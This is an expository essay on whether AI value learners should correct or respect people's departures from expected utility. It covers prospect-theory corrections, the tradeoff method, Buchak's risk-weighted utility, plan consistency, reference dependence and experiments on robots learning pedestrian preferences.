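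In the probability-equivalence session, the median student found 24 years in state A as good as a 68% chance of 24 healthy years and a 32% chance of immediate death. In two other sessions, each student faced a lottery with the probability they had named. In one, students said how many years in state A for sure would be as good as the lottery, and in the other, they said how many healthy years the lottery would have to offer to be as good as 24 years in state A. Under expected utility, both answers should have been 24 years, but the medians were 27 and 28. In the last two sessions, neither option was certain. The table shows the utility of state A that the median answers imply, if each year of life counts equally.

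| What the student adjusted | Median answer | Assuming expected utility | Corrected with the 1992 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years in a lottery, to match state A for sure | 28 years | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Chance of full health, to match state A for sure | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sure years in state A, to match a lottery | 27 years | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Chance of full health, to match a 35% chance of state A | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
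| Healthy years at a 35% chance, to match a 35% chance of state A | 11 years | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The correction brings four of the five estimates, which had been up to 0.33 apart, within 0.07 of one another. But it moves the estimate in the fourth row, which had been close to the one in the last row, far from the other four. The formula assumes that the students overweighted a 17% chance as heavily as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects would have, and apparently they did not. In the 2001 experiment, the correction had closed the gap between certainty equivalence and probability equivalence, but here it overshot, and certainty equivalence now gave the higher utility.

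Bleichrodt and colleagues made 60 pairwise comparisons of methods across both health states and all three durations. Under expected utility, 44 showed significant differences. Using the 1992 parameters reduced this to 33, and using parameters estimated from the students' own answers reduced it to 15. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimation chose the parameters that brought each student's five utilities closest together.

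The last two rows of the table suggest a simpler remedy, avoiding sure things in the questions. These two methods gave uncorrected utilities of 0.49 and 0.46, and their results did not differ significantly for either health state. But this agreement depends on counting every year of life equally. When the researchers gave later years less weight, as the students' answers suggested they should, the two methods disagreed significantly throughout.

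### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe's method also compares only risky options, but it requires no estimate of the weights. In one of their experiments, people imagined choosing between two investments in a foreign country where one of two candidates would win an election. The common investment paid 80,000 marks if the first candidate won and 100,000 if the second did. The new investment paid only 10,000 if the first candidate won, and the subject named the payoff under the second candidate, x₁, that would make the two investments equally attractive. The experimenters then replaced the 100,000 in the common investment with x₁ and asked again, which gave x₂.

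Let π be the weight that the subject gives to the second candidate's victory. The two answers imply

πu(x₁) + (1−π)u(10) = πu(100) + (1−π)u(80),

πu(x₂) + (1−π)u(10) = πu(x₁) + (1−π)u(80).

Rearranging both, we find that π(u(x₁) − u(100)) and π(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) each equal (1−π)(u(80) − u(10)). They therefore equal each other, and dividing by π leaves

u(x₁) − u(100) = u(x₂) − u(x₁).

The step from 100 to x₁ adds the same utility as the step from x₁ to x₂. The weight has cancelled, so this result holds even if the subject distorts probabilities or nobody knows the candidates' chances. It requires only that the weight stay the same from one question to the next. Under rank-dependent utility it does, because the second candidate's victory always brings the better payoff.

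Each further question adds another step of equal utility. Starting from 100, thirteen finance researchers at Mannheim gave average answers of 215, 345, 503 and 709. Their steps widened from 115 to 206, so extra money mattered less to them the more they had. This conclusion does not depend on how they felt about risk.

Wakker and Deneffe also asked people to choose between two operations, where how long they would live depended on which of two diseases they had. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If we set the utility of 6 years to 0 and that of each person's last answer to 1, this method gives their first three answers utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Twenty of the subjects also answered probability-equivalence questions about their own first three answers, which gave average utilities of 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88.

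This provides a check on the 2001 formula, because the tradeoff method does not rely on the same parameters. Applied to the three averages, the formula gives 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61. The correction is a large improvement for the shortest duration and a smaller one for the middle duration, but it leaves the utility of the longest slightly further from 0.75. The formula also understates the difference in utility between the shortest and longest durations, giving 0.30 where the tradeoff method gives 0.50.

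People also seemed more cautious about years of life than about money. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that the utility of life years flattens faster than the utility of money. But the two curves did not differ significantly when measured with the tradeoff method, so Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution to larger departures from expected utility. Economists later found no significant difference between tradeoff utilities and people's direct judgements, with no risk involved, of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another. This is probably the best evidence that people have underlying values for the correction to recover.

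One drawback of the method is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. In the operations experiment, Wakker and Deneffe excluded nine of their 54 subjects for incomplete or inconsistent answers, and four more because no lifespan was long enough to match the last option. A value learner would also have to ask the questions itself, since everyday choices rarely come in matched pairs like these.

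More importantly, using the method does not commit a designer to any particular way of acting on the utilities it measures. A designer who wanted to respect the woman's caution could use it to find her utilities and then put her probability weights back before choosing for her. Measuring utility without the weights is useful on either view, and correctors differ in leaving the weights out when they choose for her.

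### Whether the correction fits the person

Correcting utilities can change a treatment's estimated cost-effectiveness. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, consider people with moderate trouble walking and slight pain. The standard gamble gives their condition a utility of 0.706. The time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years are as good as a longer life in that condition, gives 0.605. A treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores full health would cost about €68,000 per quality-adjusted life-year on the first figure and €51,000 on the second. After correction, the utilities are 0.44 and 0.46, and the cost per quality-adjusted life-year is between €36,000 and €37,000 with either method.

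The agreement between the two methods may not show that the correction works, because any formula that pushes answers towards the middle of the scale will bring them closer together, whether or not it brings them closer to the truth. Lipman and colleagues raise this worry too. They note that full health stays fixed at 1 while the corrected utilities of mild conditions fall, so cures become more valuable relative to other treatments, and that nobody yet knows whether this reflects what people want. They would check the corrected figures with the respondents in personal interviews before using them in policy. The narrow range of corrected utilities in Wakker and Deneffe's data gives some reason to share their concern.

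Another objection is that most corrections apply average parameters to everyone. Suppose a patient does maximise expected utility and would accept up to a 10% risk of death to be cured, so the utility of her condition is 0.9. The 2001 formula adjusts for loss aversion and the overweighting of small risks, neither of which affects her choices, and so wrongly lowers the figure to 0.65. People do differ this much. In the 2007 experiment, the median λ was between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on the question, and the middle half of the students typically spanned a range of 1.5.

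The natural reply to the charge that the correction uses someone else's weights is to estimate the parameters for each person. In *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) developed a way to measure an individual's loss aversion without assuming any particular formula for the utility or weighting functions. The corrected figures of 0.44 and 0.46 come from a study that used an adapted version of such a method, so individual measurement is feasible, but those figures also prompted the worry about compression. Measuring each person separately still cannot show that a person's own weights are errors.

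Lipman and colleagues, who are health economists, accept that loss aversion may be a real preference, and that society may value preventing a loss of health more than achieving an equal gain. They would still remove loss aversion from the utilities and let policymakers give extra weight to prevented losses where they think it right. A value learner could similarly estimate utility and loss aversion separately, and let the person decide whether loss aversion should count.

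### The hidden rational self

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the idea of removing distortions to find what someone truly prefers. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. But psychologists have not found any such agent. They explain choices by attention, feeling and comparison, and these processes need not be interfering with another that would otherwise produce consistent preferences. Flawless reasoning would not necessarily make someone's preferences consistent either. A person can understand Allais's tickets perfectly and still care more about losing a certain million than about a slightly smaller chance of winning.

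The objection applies fully to the 2001 formulas. Using them requires assuming that, once we remove the probability weights and loss aversion, what remains is what the person wants their choices under risk to maximise. That goes beyond correcting a misunderstanding, such as someone's belief that a 10% chance is really 19%.

A defender can reply that the analyst constructs a coherent set of preferences with the client rather than discovering one that already existed. Wakker and Deneffe describe their aim as building a utility function that is both rational and representative of the client. This avoids assuming a hidden self, but it works best when the client takes part and can reject the result. Savage built his own preferences, whereas a system that applies a formula to someone's past choices constructs their preferences for them. The agreement between tradeoff utilities and judgements made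 without risk is a better reply to the claim that there is nothing to recover. It supports a stable scale of how much people want things, though it does not show that they want to choose between gambles by the average on that scale.

### When is a choice improvable?

Welfare economists have looked for ways to identify mistakes without assuming in advance what a rational person would choose. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. They distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. People may misunderstand their options or the consequences, fail to find the best option by their own standards, or have the wrong standards.

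Their definition allows the person's objective to be any ranking of probability distributions, with expected utility as one special case. So violating independence does not by itself make a choice improvable. If someone understands the options and chooses what they think best, correcting the choice requires claiming that their standards are wrong. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove this claim.

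They then tested three methods of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Much of the analysis concerned caution about small bets and the certainty effect in problems like those with $30 and $45. The most established method, which checks whether people understood the problem, gave no grounds for treating either pattern as a mistake. But it missed a substantial share of the bad choices in tasks without risk, where the experimenters knew the right answer, so passing this test does not show that a choice was sound.

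A second method, which relies on people's confidence in their choices, suggested that choices lacking the two patterns could be improved, the opposite of the correctors' view. But low confidence turned out to be a poor guide. People often reported it because they were unsure how a gamble would turn out or found the options about equally good. The third method looks for the same patterns in tasks that resemble lotteries but involve no risk, where the patterns can only be errors. The initial results suggested that both patterns were mistakes, but some people had wrongly thought that the riskless tasks involved risk. Among those who understood the tasks, the patterns were much weaker in the riskless tasks and remained strong in the risky ones.

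A learner that followed this approach would set aside choices it had reason to think mistaken and infer values from the rest. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to discard a sound choice than to miss a faulty one, because an intervention may overrule what the person freely chose. The 2001 formulas have the opposite bias, since they adjust every answer about risk, including answers from people who understood the question and would stand by what they said.

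## The case for respecting a person's attitude to risk

Some people fully understand Allais's problems and stand by both of their answers, and Allais thought they were right to. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) uses the records of a 1952 conference in Paris to show that Allais meant his two choices as an argument about rationality, though economists now mostly use them as evidence about how people behave. Nearly everyone at the conference already accepted that expected utility describes real people badly. The American economist Paul Samuelson, one of the theory's strongest supporters there, had given up on its empirical validity and defended it only as a norm. They disagreed about whether a rational person has to follow it. If she doesn't have to, a value learner that corrects her risky choices may be overruling someone who has made no mistake.

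### Allais's reasonable person

Allais required only that a rational person rank her options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never pick a lottery if another gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. Someone can meet all these requirements and still violate independence.

Because an opponent could answer that the list was too short, Allais also appealed to the choices of people who understand probability and whom others regard as rational. He argued that a very prudent person can reasonably insist on the sure million and still take more risk when neither option is certain. He also argued that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so eleven tickets that pay a million can matter differently to her depending on whether the other 89 also pay a million or pay nothing.

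The second reason applies even where nothing is certain. At the conference, a French engineer named Morlat described a choice between a 1% and a 2% risk of the guillotine. The higher risk came with a 50% chance of a million francs, and the lower with a 50% chance of 2,000. Anyone who survived without winning the prize received 1,000 francs. In a second problem, the prizes and the chances of winning them were the same, but the risks of death were 49% and 50%. Many people whom Morlat considered reasonable accepted the extra percentage point of risk in the second problem but refused it in the first, although independence requires the same choice in both.

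Mongin points out that, given these reasons, Allais's choices are rationally permissible but not required, since a consistent person may or may not care about certainty. Allais sometimes wanted the stronger conclusion that following expected utility can itself be irrational for a very prudent person. The weaker conclusion is enough for a value learner, because if a person's choices are rationally permissible, a system acting for them cannot justify changing those choices by calling them irrational.

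### Risk-weighted expected utility

Allais's cases leave open how a reasonable person should value other lotteries. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a general answer in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) illustrates it with a man choosing between a dull, stable job and a risky start-up. The stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so expected utility theory narrowly favours the start-up.

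We can do the same sum in steps. At the start-up he gets a utility of at least 1 whatever happens. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by the chance of getting it. Buchak multiplies it instead by r(p), where p is that chance and the risk function r reflects how much the person cares about improvements that he might not get. If we rank the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery is

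REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never decreases. Someone with r(p) = p² counts an improvement that has an 80% chance at only 64% of its size. He values the start-up at 3.10 and takes the stable job. Someone with r(p) = √p values it at 4.88 and joins. The two men may want the same things equally strongly and agree about the chances, and on Buchak's theory both choose rationally.

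Collecting the terms that contain each u(xᵢ) gives the formula for rank-dependent utility, with r in place of w. Buchak applies the formula to the person's own degrees of belief, so it also covers cases where the chances are unknown. She does not distinguish gains from losses.

Buchak's new claim is that the formula describes good reasoning. Utilities measure how much a person wants each outcome. But a gamble will yield only one of its outcomes, so the person also has to decide how far the chance of a good one makes up for the risk of a bad one. Expected utility theory requires everyone to decide this in the same way, with r(p) = p. Buchak thinks that people are free to decide it for themselves, as part of choosing how to pursue their ends.

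Allais's choices then need no special treatment. If r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, a person prefers the sure million (worth 1) to lottery B (0.990), and D (0.020) to C (0.012). The same function fits Morlat's problem. Raising the risk of death from 1% to 2% reduces the weight on surviving by 0.0197, and raising it from 49% to 50% reduces it by about half as much.

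The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), objects that such a person's preferences do not match her estimates of what her options are worth. Buchak replies with an example in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. One bet yields a utility of 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a second yields 100 on tails and nothing otherwise. A person with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so the squared errors of her two values add up to 6,250. They would have added up to 5,000 if she had valued both bets at 50, so her values are further from the truth in every case. Buchak answers that this does not lead the person to choose an option that is worse in every case, and that the result depends on penalising large errors more heavily than small ones. The objection also assumes that 25 is a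 forecast. If it instead expresses how much she wants to hold a bet that may leave her with nothing, its distance from 100 is not an error.

### What the learner infers and how it acts

A learner based on Buchak's view has to infer a utility function and a risk function together. She proved that this is possible in principle. A person's preferences determine a single risk function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms weaker than those of expected utility theory.

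This learner can infer a person's utilities from which exchanges of outcomes she finds equally good when the ranking of events stays the same, which Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method measures. It can infer her risk function from how much she would give up in other outcomes to improve the best one. Tradeoff questions would show that the woman in the earlier example values every dollar up to $100 equally. Her certainty equivalent of $42.10 for an even chance of $100 would then show that r(0.5) = 0.421. The learner uses her weights when it chooses for her, whereas a corrector would discard them.

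Because her weights depend on rank, the learner must value each lottery as a whole. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads, and on tails leads to a second toss for $100 or nothing. The whole game is a 75% chance of $100, which someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would value at $56.25. She would value the second toss alone at $25, and if the learner treats tails as a prize of $25, it values the game at only $43.75. Expected utility gives $75 by either method. Many planning algorithms work backwards from the values of later stages, and with most risk functions this can give wrong answers.

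The learner also has to decide what counts as a final outcome, which is hard because even a million dollars is a gamble on how life with the money would go. In 2017 the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg replaced Allais's three prizes with ranges of utility centred on 0, 1 and 2. When the ranges were wide enough to be realistic, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produced the choices Allais described. Some did when the ranges were narrower, but ranges that narrow would fit only a person almost completely certain that a million would improve her life.

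Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that having $1 million mainly removes the worst possibilities, so the range of outcomes it could lead to should have a long tail of unlikely bad ones. With such tails, and a smaller difference in utility between $1 million and $5 million, r(p) = p² fits the choices for somewhat wider ranges. She adds that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find problems with both answers. If people do take prizes at face value in experiments, a learner should be careful about applying the risk functions it finds there to real money, whose effects people may rightly see as uncertain.

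Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, share Buchak's view that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They use this and other arguments to conclude, more radically, that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of aiming to satisfy anyone's preferences. But a learner can accept Buchak's view and still aim to satisfy a person's preferences, once it has represented them accurately.

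### Plans that a person later wants to abandon

The main objection to Buchak's view concerns choices made over time. It starts from reasoning that Savage thought almost everyone would accept. A businessman considering a property before an election would buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, so he should buy it now. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that one version of this case-by-case reasoning is equivalent to the axiom that Allais's choices violate when we write them out as tickets. Someone who makes those choices therefore has to reject that version. She can still accept the weaker principle that she should never choose an option whose outcome is worse whichever ticket comes up.

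We can see what she gives up by splitting the second Allais choice into two stages. There is an 89% chance that the game ends at the first stage and pays nothing. Otherwise she reaches the second stage, where she can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she plans to take the million, she has an 11% chance of $1 million overall, which is lottery C. If she plans to gamble, she has a 10% chance of $5 million overall, which is lottery D.

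Suppose that she has the probability weights from the earlier example and values $5 million 1.25 times as much as $1 million. With the utility of $1 million set to 1, the options are worth:

| | Before the game | At the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million | 0.195 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.233 | 0.905 |

She plans to gamble, but if she reaches the second stage, she wants the million instead. A dealer could exploit this by giving her a ticket for the million and then, for a small fee, letting her exchange it for the gamble. If she reaches the second stage, he charges another small fee to exchange it back. Whether or not she reaches that stage, she ends up with less than if she had kept the first ticket.

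If she foresees the switch, she may accept worse odds to prevent it. If she remains free to switch, she will in effect end up with an 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.195 to her. She would prefer a binding 8% chance of $5 million, which is worth 0.209. But she could have had a 10% chance of the same $5 million just by sticking to her plan.

Other people with Allais's preferences run into trouble in the first problem. Someone with r(p) = p² who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million plans to gamble at the second stage when the 89% chance pays nothing, and she still wants to gamble when she gets there. If the 89% chance pays $1 million instead, she plans to take the million at the second stage, because that plan guarantees her $1 million, but when she gets there she wants to gamble. The second stage offers the same options in both problems, so anyone with Allais's preferences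 who looks only at what lies ahead will choose the same way in both and must abandon one of the two plans.

One response is sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will do later and chooses only among plans that she will carry out. She knows that she would take the million, so she never pays for the first exchange, and the dealer earns nothing. But she will still give up two percentage points to commit herself in advance. Rachael Briggs has argued that sophistication does not make such a person rational over time, which Buchak disputes. People often accept a loss to bind themselves, and this may be sensible for a person who cannot trust herself. It is still a real loss, though, and someone who maximises expected utility never has to accept it.

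A resolute person avoids this loss by adopting the best plan and carrying it out. She keeps her 10% chance of $5 million, but if she reaches the second stage, she must refuse a guaranteed $1 million that she would accept if she faced the same choice without an earlier plan.

Allais rejected the premise that plans and later choices have to agree. Samuelson had argued in Paris that when two lotteries share a part, a person should compare them as she would if that part were already ruled out. Allais replied that she judges all the chances together before the draw but only the remaining ones afterwards, so the two judgements concern different things. The economist Mark Machina developed a similar reply in 1989, arguing that risks she has already run can still bear on what she should do next. If she accepted an 89% chance of nothing for the sake of $5 million, she may have good reason to go through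 with the gamble.

Many people seem to avoid the conflict in another way. In the two-stage game from 1981, most people chose the sure $30 in advance, and they probably would have chosen it at the second stage too. A dealer could not exploit them by offering exchanges along the way. But they do not treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. According to Mongin, the economist Uzi Segal argued that theorists should give up this equivalence and keep independence.

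For a value learner, the objection raises the practical question of whether to hold someone to a plan. Suppose a system is carrying out the woman's plan to gamble, and at the second stage she asks for the million. The system could hold her to the plan without charging a fee, which would give her the benefit of resolute choice with no effort on her part. This would respect her attitude to risk if she had asked for it beforehand. Otherwise, the system would be refusing a clear request because of a preference she no longer has. Her utilities and risk function do not determine whether she wants to be held to her plan, so the system has to find that out separately.

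### Putting regret into the outcome

Some philosophers accept Allais's choices and keep expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. John Broome argued that we should treat two outcomes as different whenever it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Getting nothing may bring bitter regret if you turned down a guaranteed million, but perhaps not if the lottery was always likely to pay nothing. If so, the "$0" in lottery B is a different outcome from the "$0" in lotteries C and D, and the choices no longer contradict expected utility.

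The regret has to be large. Set the utility of nothing without regret to 0 and let regret lower it by ρ. Preferring A to B then requires

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) − 0.01ρ, or ρ > 10u(5) − 11u(1).

If $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million, the regret must be more than nine times as bad as getting $1 million is good. If $5 million is worth only 1.25 times as much, the regret must be more than 1.5 times as bad.

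A learner that accepts this explanation has to value more than money, which can change what it chooses for her. Suppose that $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million and that ρ is 10. She would take the sure million herself. But if the learner chooses for her and she never finds out that a sure million was available, she cannot regret losing it. The learner should then choose lottery B, which has an expected utility of 1.09 against 1 for the million. A learner that explained the same choices by r(p) = p² would take the million whether she knew about it or not. To tell the explanations apart, the learner could ask her which option she would want it to choose if she would never find out about the other.

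If we may redescribe "$1 million in lottery A" and "$1 million in lottery B" as different outcomes whenever a person's choices require it, we can make expected utility theory fit any preferences, and no choice could count against the redescription. Buchak points out that we could then attribute many different utility functions, and any probabilities, to the same person. A learner could not use one choice to predict another, because every new lottery would contain outcomes that did not appear in earlier ones.

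Pettigrew's more disciplined version divides what an outcome contributes to a lottery's risk-weighted value by the outcome's probability to get a new utility. Buchak accepts that this always works but objects to it, and an example helps show why. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² faces a 30% chance of a utility of 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. The lottery's risk-weighted value is 4.14. Pettigrew's method gives the three outcomes new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected value is also 4.14.

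The best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each of the original utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it changes the new utilities to 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome has the lowest utility again. An order that depends on an arbitrary choice of zero cannot express how much she wants each outcome. The learner would also need her original utilities and risk function to calculate the new ones. This version therefore preserves the expected utility formula without changing what the learner has to find out or do.

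### Which departures deserve respect

Buchak defends only some of the departures from expected utility that prospect theory describes. The philosopher James Joyce has suggested that Allais's choices come from loss aversion combined with a shifting idea of the status quo. A person offered a guaranteed million may think of it as already hers, so that getting nothing in lottery B feels like a loss. In the second problem no million is guaranteed, so getting nothing doesn't feel like a loss. Buchak agrees with Joyce that this combination is irrational, but thinks that many people have better reasons for their choices.

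The little evidence available supports both explanations. In 2003 Adam Oliver gave 38 people a version of Allais's problems about health, and 14 showed the Allais pattern. Seven of these explained both of their choices. Two people's reasons suggest weighting by rank, two people's suggest a shifting status quo, and three people's mixed the two. Seven people are too few to estimate how common each reason is, but their answers show that the same pair of choices may deserve respect in one person and correction in another.

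Weighting by rank has the strongest defence. It depends only on final outcomes and their chances, so rewording a question gives no reason to change it, and people can explain why they give the worst cases extra weight. This explanation supports a function like p², which reduces the weight of every uncertain improvement. It does not explain why the woman in the earlier example gives a 10% chance of the best prize a weight of 0.186. Buchak's theory permits that weight, but justifying it requires a different reason, such as a special interest in the best cases. If she is just overestimating how likely 10% is, she is making a mistake about the chances, and no one has to respect it. In cumulative prospect theory, a new reference point can also change the weights when the final outcomes and their chances stay the same, which Buchak's defence does not cover.

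Loss aversion is harder to judge, because losing something may really feel worse than never having had it. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, work out when the answer matters. In their model, which involves no risk, a person's choices maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, s),

where x is the amount of some good, y is money spent on everything else and v is the effect of comparing x with a reference point s. Her welfare is u(x) + y + πv(x, s). Setting π to 1 respects the comparison as a preference, and setting it to 0 removes it as a bias.

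Reck and Seibold apply the model to German workers, many of whom retire at exactly the official normal age and seem to experience work beyond it as a loss of leisure. In their 2025 simulations, raising the normal age from 65 to 66 improved welfare by €7,600 per retiree if loss aversion is a bias and by €8,700 if it is a preference. The reform helps by moving people away from retiring too early if loss aversion is a bias, and by making less of their working life feel like a loss if it is a preference. Both totals include savings to the pension system. On either view, retirees themselves gained if their pensions stayed the same and lost if the reform also cut their benefits.

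By contrast, a larger financial reward for retiring late improved welfare by €8,200 per retiree if loss aversion is a bias, but reduced it by €500 if loss aversion is a preference. A learner can therefore sometimes act without deciding whether to respect loss aversion, but in other cases that decision determines whether an action helps or harms.

Respecting loss aversion also creates an awkward incentive to lower people's reference points. In the simplest version of the model, lowering a person's reference point never makes her worse off, and Reck and Seibold note that this would imply setting the normal retirement age as high as possible. They think that losses of other goods, such as consumption, would limit this in practice. The problem is worse if gains also feel good in their own right. Lowering the reference point then always helps if comparing outcomes with it reflects a preference,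 whereas if the comparison is a bias, lowering it stops helping once it no longer affects what she chooses. A system that respected such a preference and could influence what people expect would always have a reason to make them expect less.

Shifts in the reference point deserve the least respect, particularly when the wording of a question causes them. The woman's answers to the analyst's two questions implied different utilities for the same $42.10, although she wanted the money equally in both cases. Armendt suggests in *On Risk and Rationality* that a theory of rational choice can distinguish gains from losses without endorsing every way people set the reference point. A learner could follow this suggestion by measuring losses from positions that the person herself recognises, such as her present savings or health. If a loss appears under only one wording, the learner could rephrase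 the question before deciding what she wants.

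## The case for building the departures into the learner's model

A learner has to know the woman's probability weights just as accurately whether it is going to correct them or respect them. People who want to build departures from expected utility into the learner's model start from this point. They think the learner should first predict choices accurately, by estimating a person's utilities, probability weights and loss aversion together. It should store these as separate quantities, so that the designer or the person can decide later which of them the system acts on.

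Such a learner would store the value the woman puts on money separately from her probability weights. It could then calculate both what she would pay for a lottery ticket and what the ticket would be worth to her if she weighted outcomes by their actual probabilities.

### Fitting values and weights together

Tung and colleagues built a learner of this kind for a robot that moves among pedestrians. In each scene, the simulated robot can take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Pedestrians react unpredictably, so the same action can end well or badly. The researchers therefore simulated every action 50 times and recorded five features of each run, which makes each action a lottery over 50 equally likely outcomes.

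The learner models how a person compares two of these lotteries. It starts with the utility of a single run, which is a weighted sum of the run's features:

u = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + θ₄f₄ + θ₅f₅.

The feature weights θ express what the person cares about. The simulated people's weights were 0.30 for the robot's progress towards its goal, 0.10 for its distance from pedestrians, 0.05 for a smooth path, −0.25 for collisions and −0.20 for making pedestrians change course.

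The learner then treats the 50 utilities as gains and losses from a reference point and values the whole lottery by cumulative prospect theory, with a weighting function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

with δ in place of γ for losses. This function has the same general shape as Tversky and Kahneman's. The noisily rational formula then turns the values of two actions into the probability that the person prefers the first.

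The learner uses only the person's comparisons to estimate the feature weights and prospect-theory parameters that together make those comparisons most probable. If λ, γ, δ and the exponents of the value function all equal 1, the model reduces to expected utility, so the learner could in principle infer that a person maximises expected utility.

A made-up choice shows what the extra parameters are for. Suppose a quick route has a utility of 0.20 in 49 runs out of 50 and −0.60 in the one where the robot bumps into somebody. A slow route has a utility of 0.15 every time. The quick route has the higher expected utility, 0.184. But a person with a reference point of zero and the parameters 0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69 gives the collision a weight of 0.077 instead of 0.02, then multiplies it by 2.25 for loss aversion. This person values the quick route at 0.11 and the slow one at 0.19, so they choose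 the slow one. A learner that assumes expected utility and has the other utilities right can explain this choice only by giving the collision a utility below −2.3, almost four times as bad as it really is.

Tung and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated people. One maximised expected utility, another had the 1992 parameters, and a more extreme one had exponents of 0.80, a λ of 3 and weighting parameters of 0.50. The second differed slightly from Tversky and Kahneman's median student, because the simulation used Prelec's weighting formula with a value of 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated for their own. In Prelec's formula, that value gives a 50% chance of a gain a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.42.

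The researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds and tested the learners on new scenes. For both simulated people who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better. Its errors shrank steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's errors stayed higher. For the simulated person who maximised expected utility, the simpler expected-utility learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner had to use some of the data to estimate parameters that made no difference.

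These conditions favoured both learners, since each faced a simulated person who chose exactly as its model assumed. The experiment shows how much worse a learner does with a wrong model when people obey prospect theory, but not how often people obey it. Some of the evidence on real choices casts doubt on how often they do.

### What the robot's regret measures

Tung and colleagues scored the learners by "action regret", which is the value of the action the simulated person would choose minus the value of the action the learner chose. They do not say whether "value" means the person's prospect-theory value or the expected utility of the outcomes.

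Whether regret is measured by the person's prospect-theory value or by expected utility matters a great deal to the debate over correcting or respecting departures from expected utility. In the made-up example, the person takes the slow route. If a robot takes the quick one, its regret is about 0.08 by the person's prospect-theory value but −0.034 by expected utility, because by that standard it has done better than the person would have. A regret that turns negative whenever the robot improves on the person's choice would be an odd measure of failure, so the prospect-theory value is the more natural reading of regret.

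On that reading, the score already assumes that the robot should respect the person's attitude to risk. A robot that learned every feature weight perfectly and then removed the probability weights would score badly. The low regret of the prospect-theory learner is therefore good evidence that it can predict what such a person would choose. Someone who favours correction would want to know how close the estimated θ came to the true one, which Tung and colleagues do not report. Two sets of estimates can predict nearly the same choices while attributing them to different combinations of values and probability weights. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies the related problem of inferring a utility function from a person's behaviour.

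*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020), an earlier paper, did compare the estimates with the truth. It simulated pairs of people leaving a room by different doors without colliding. Each person had to guess what the other would do, and weighted the possibilities as prospect theory describes. Some looked one step ahead in this guessing and others two. From 100 pairs of paths, the learner estimated how much each person valued being in each part of the room, how they weighted probabilities and how many steps ahead they looked.

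The estimated values correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89 for the two people. For a learner that assumed expected utility, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.46. But that learner also ignored the limits on people's reasoning and assumed each person knew the other's path in advance, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the probability weights.

### Predicting real people

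The idea of inferring rewards from risk-sensitive people is older than either experiment. Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar published work on inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in 2019. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.) *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) put simulated players who follow prospect theory into repeated games. Most of this research uses simulated people, but some of it has applied prospect theory to real ones.

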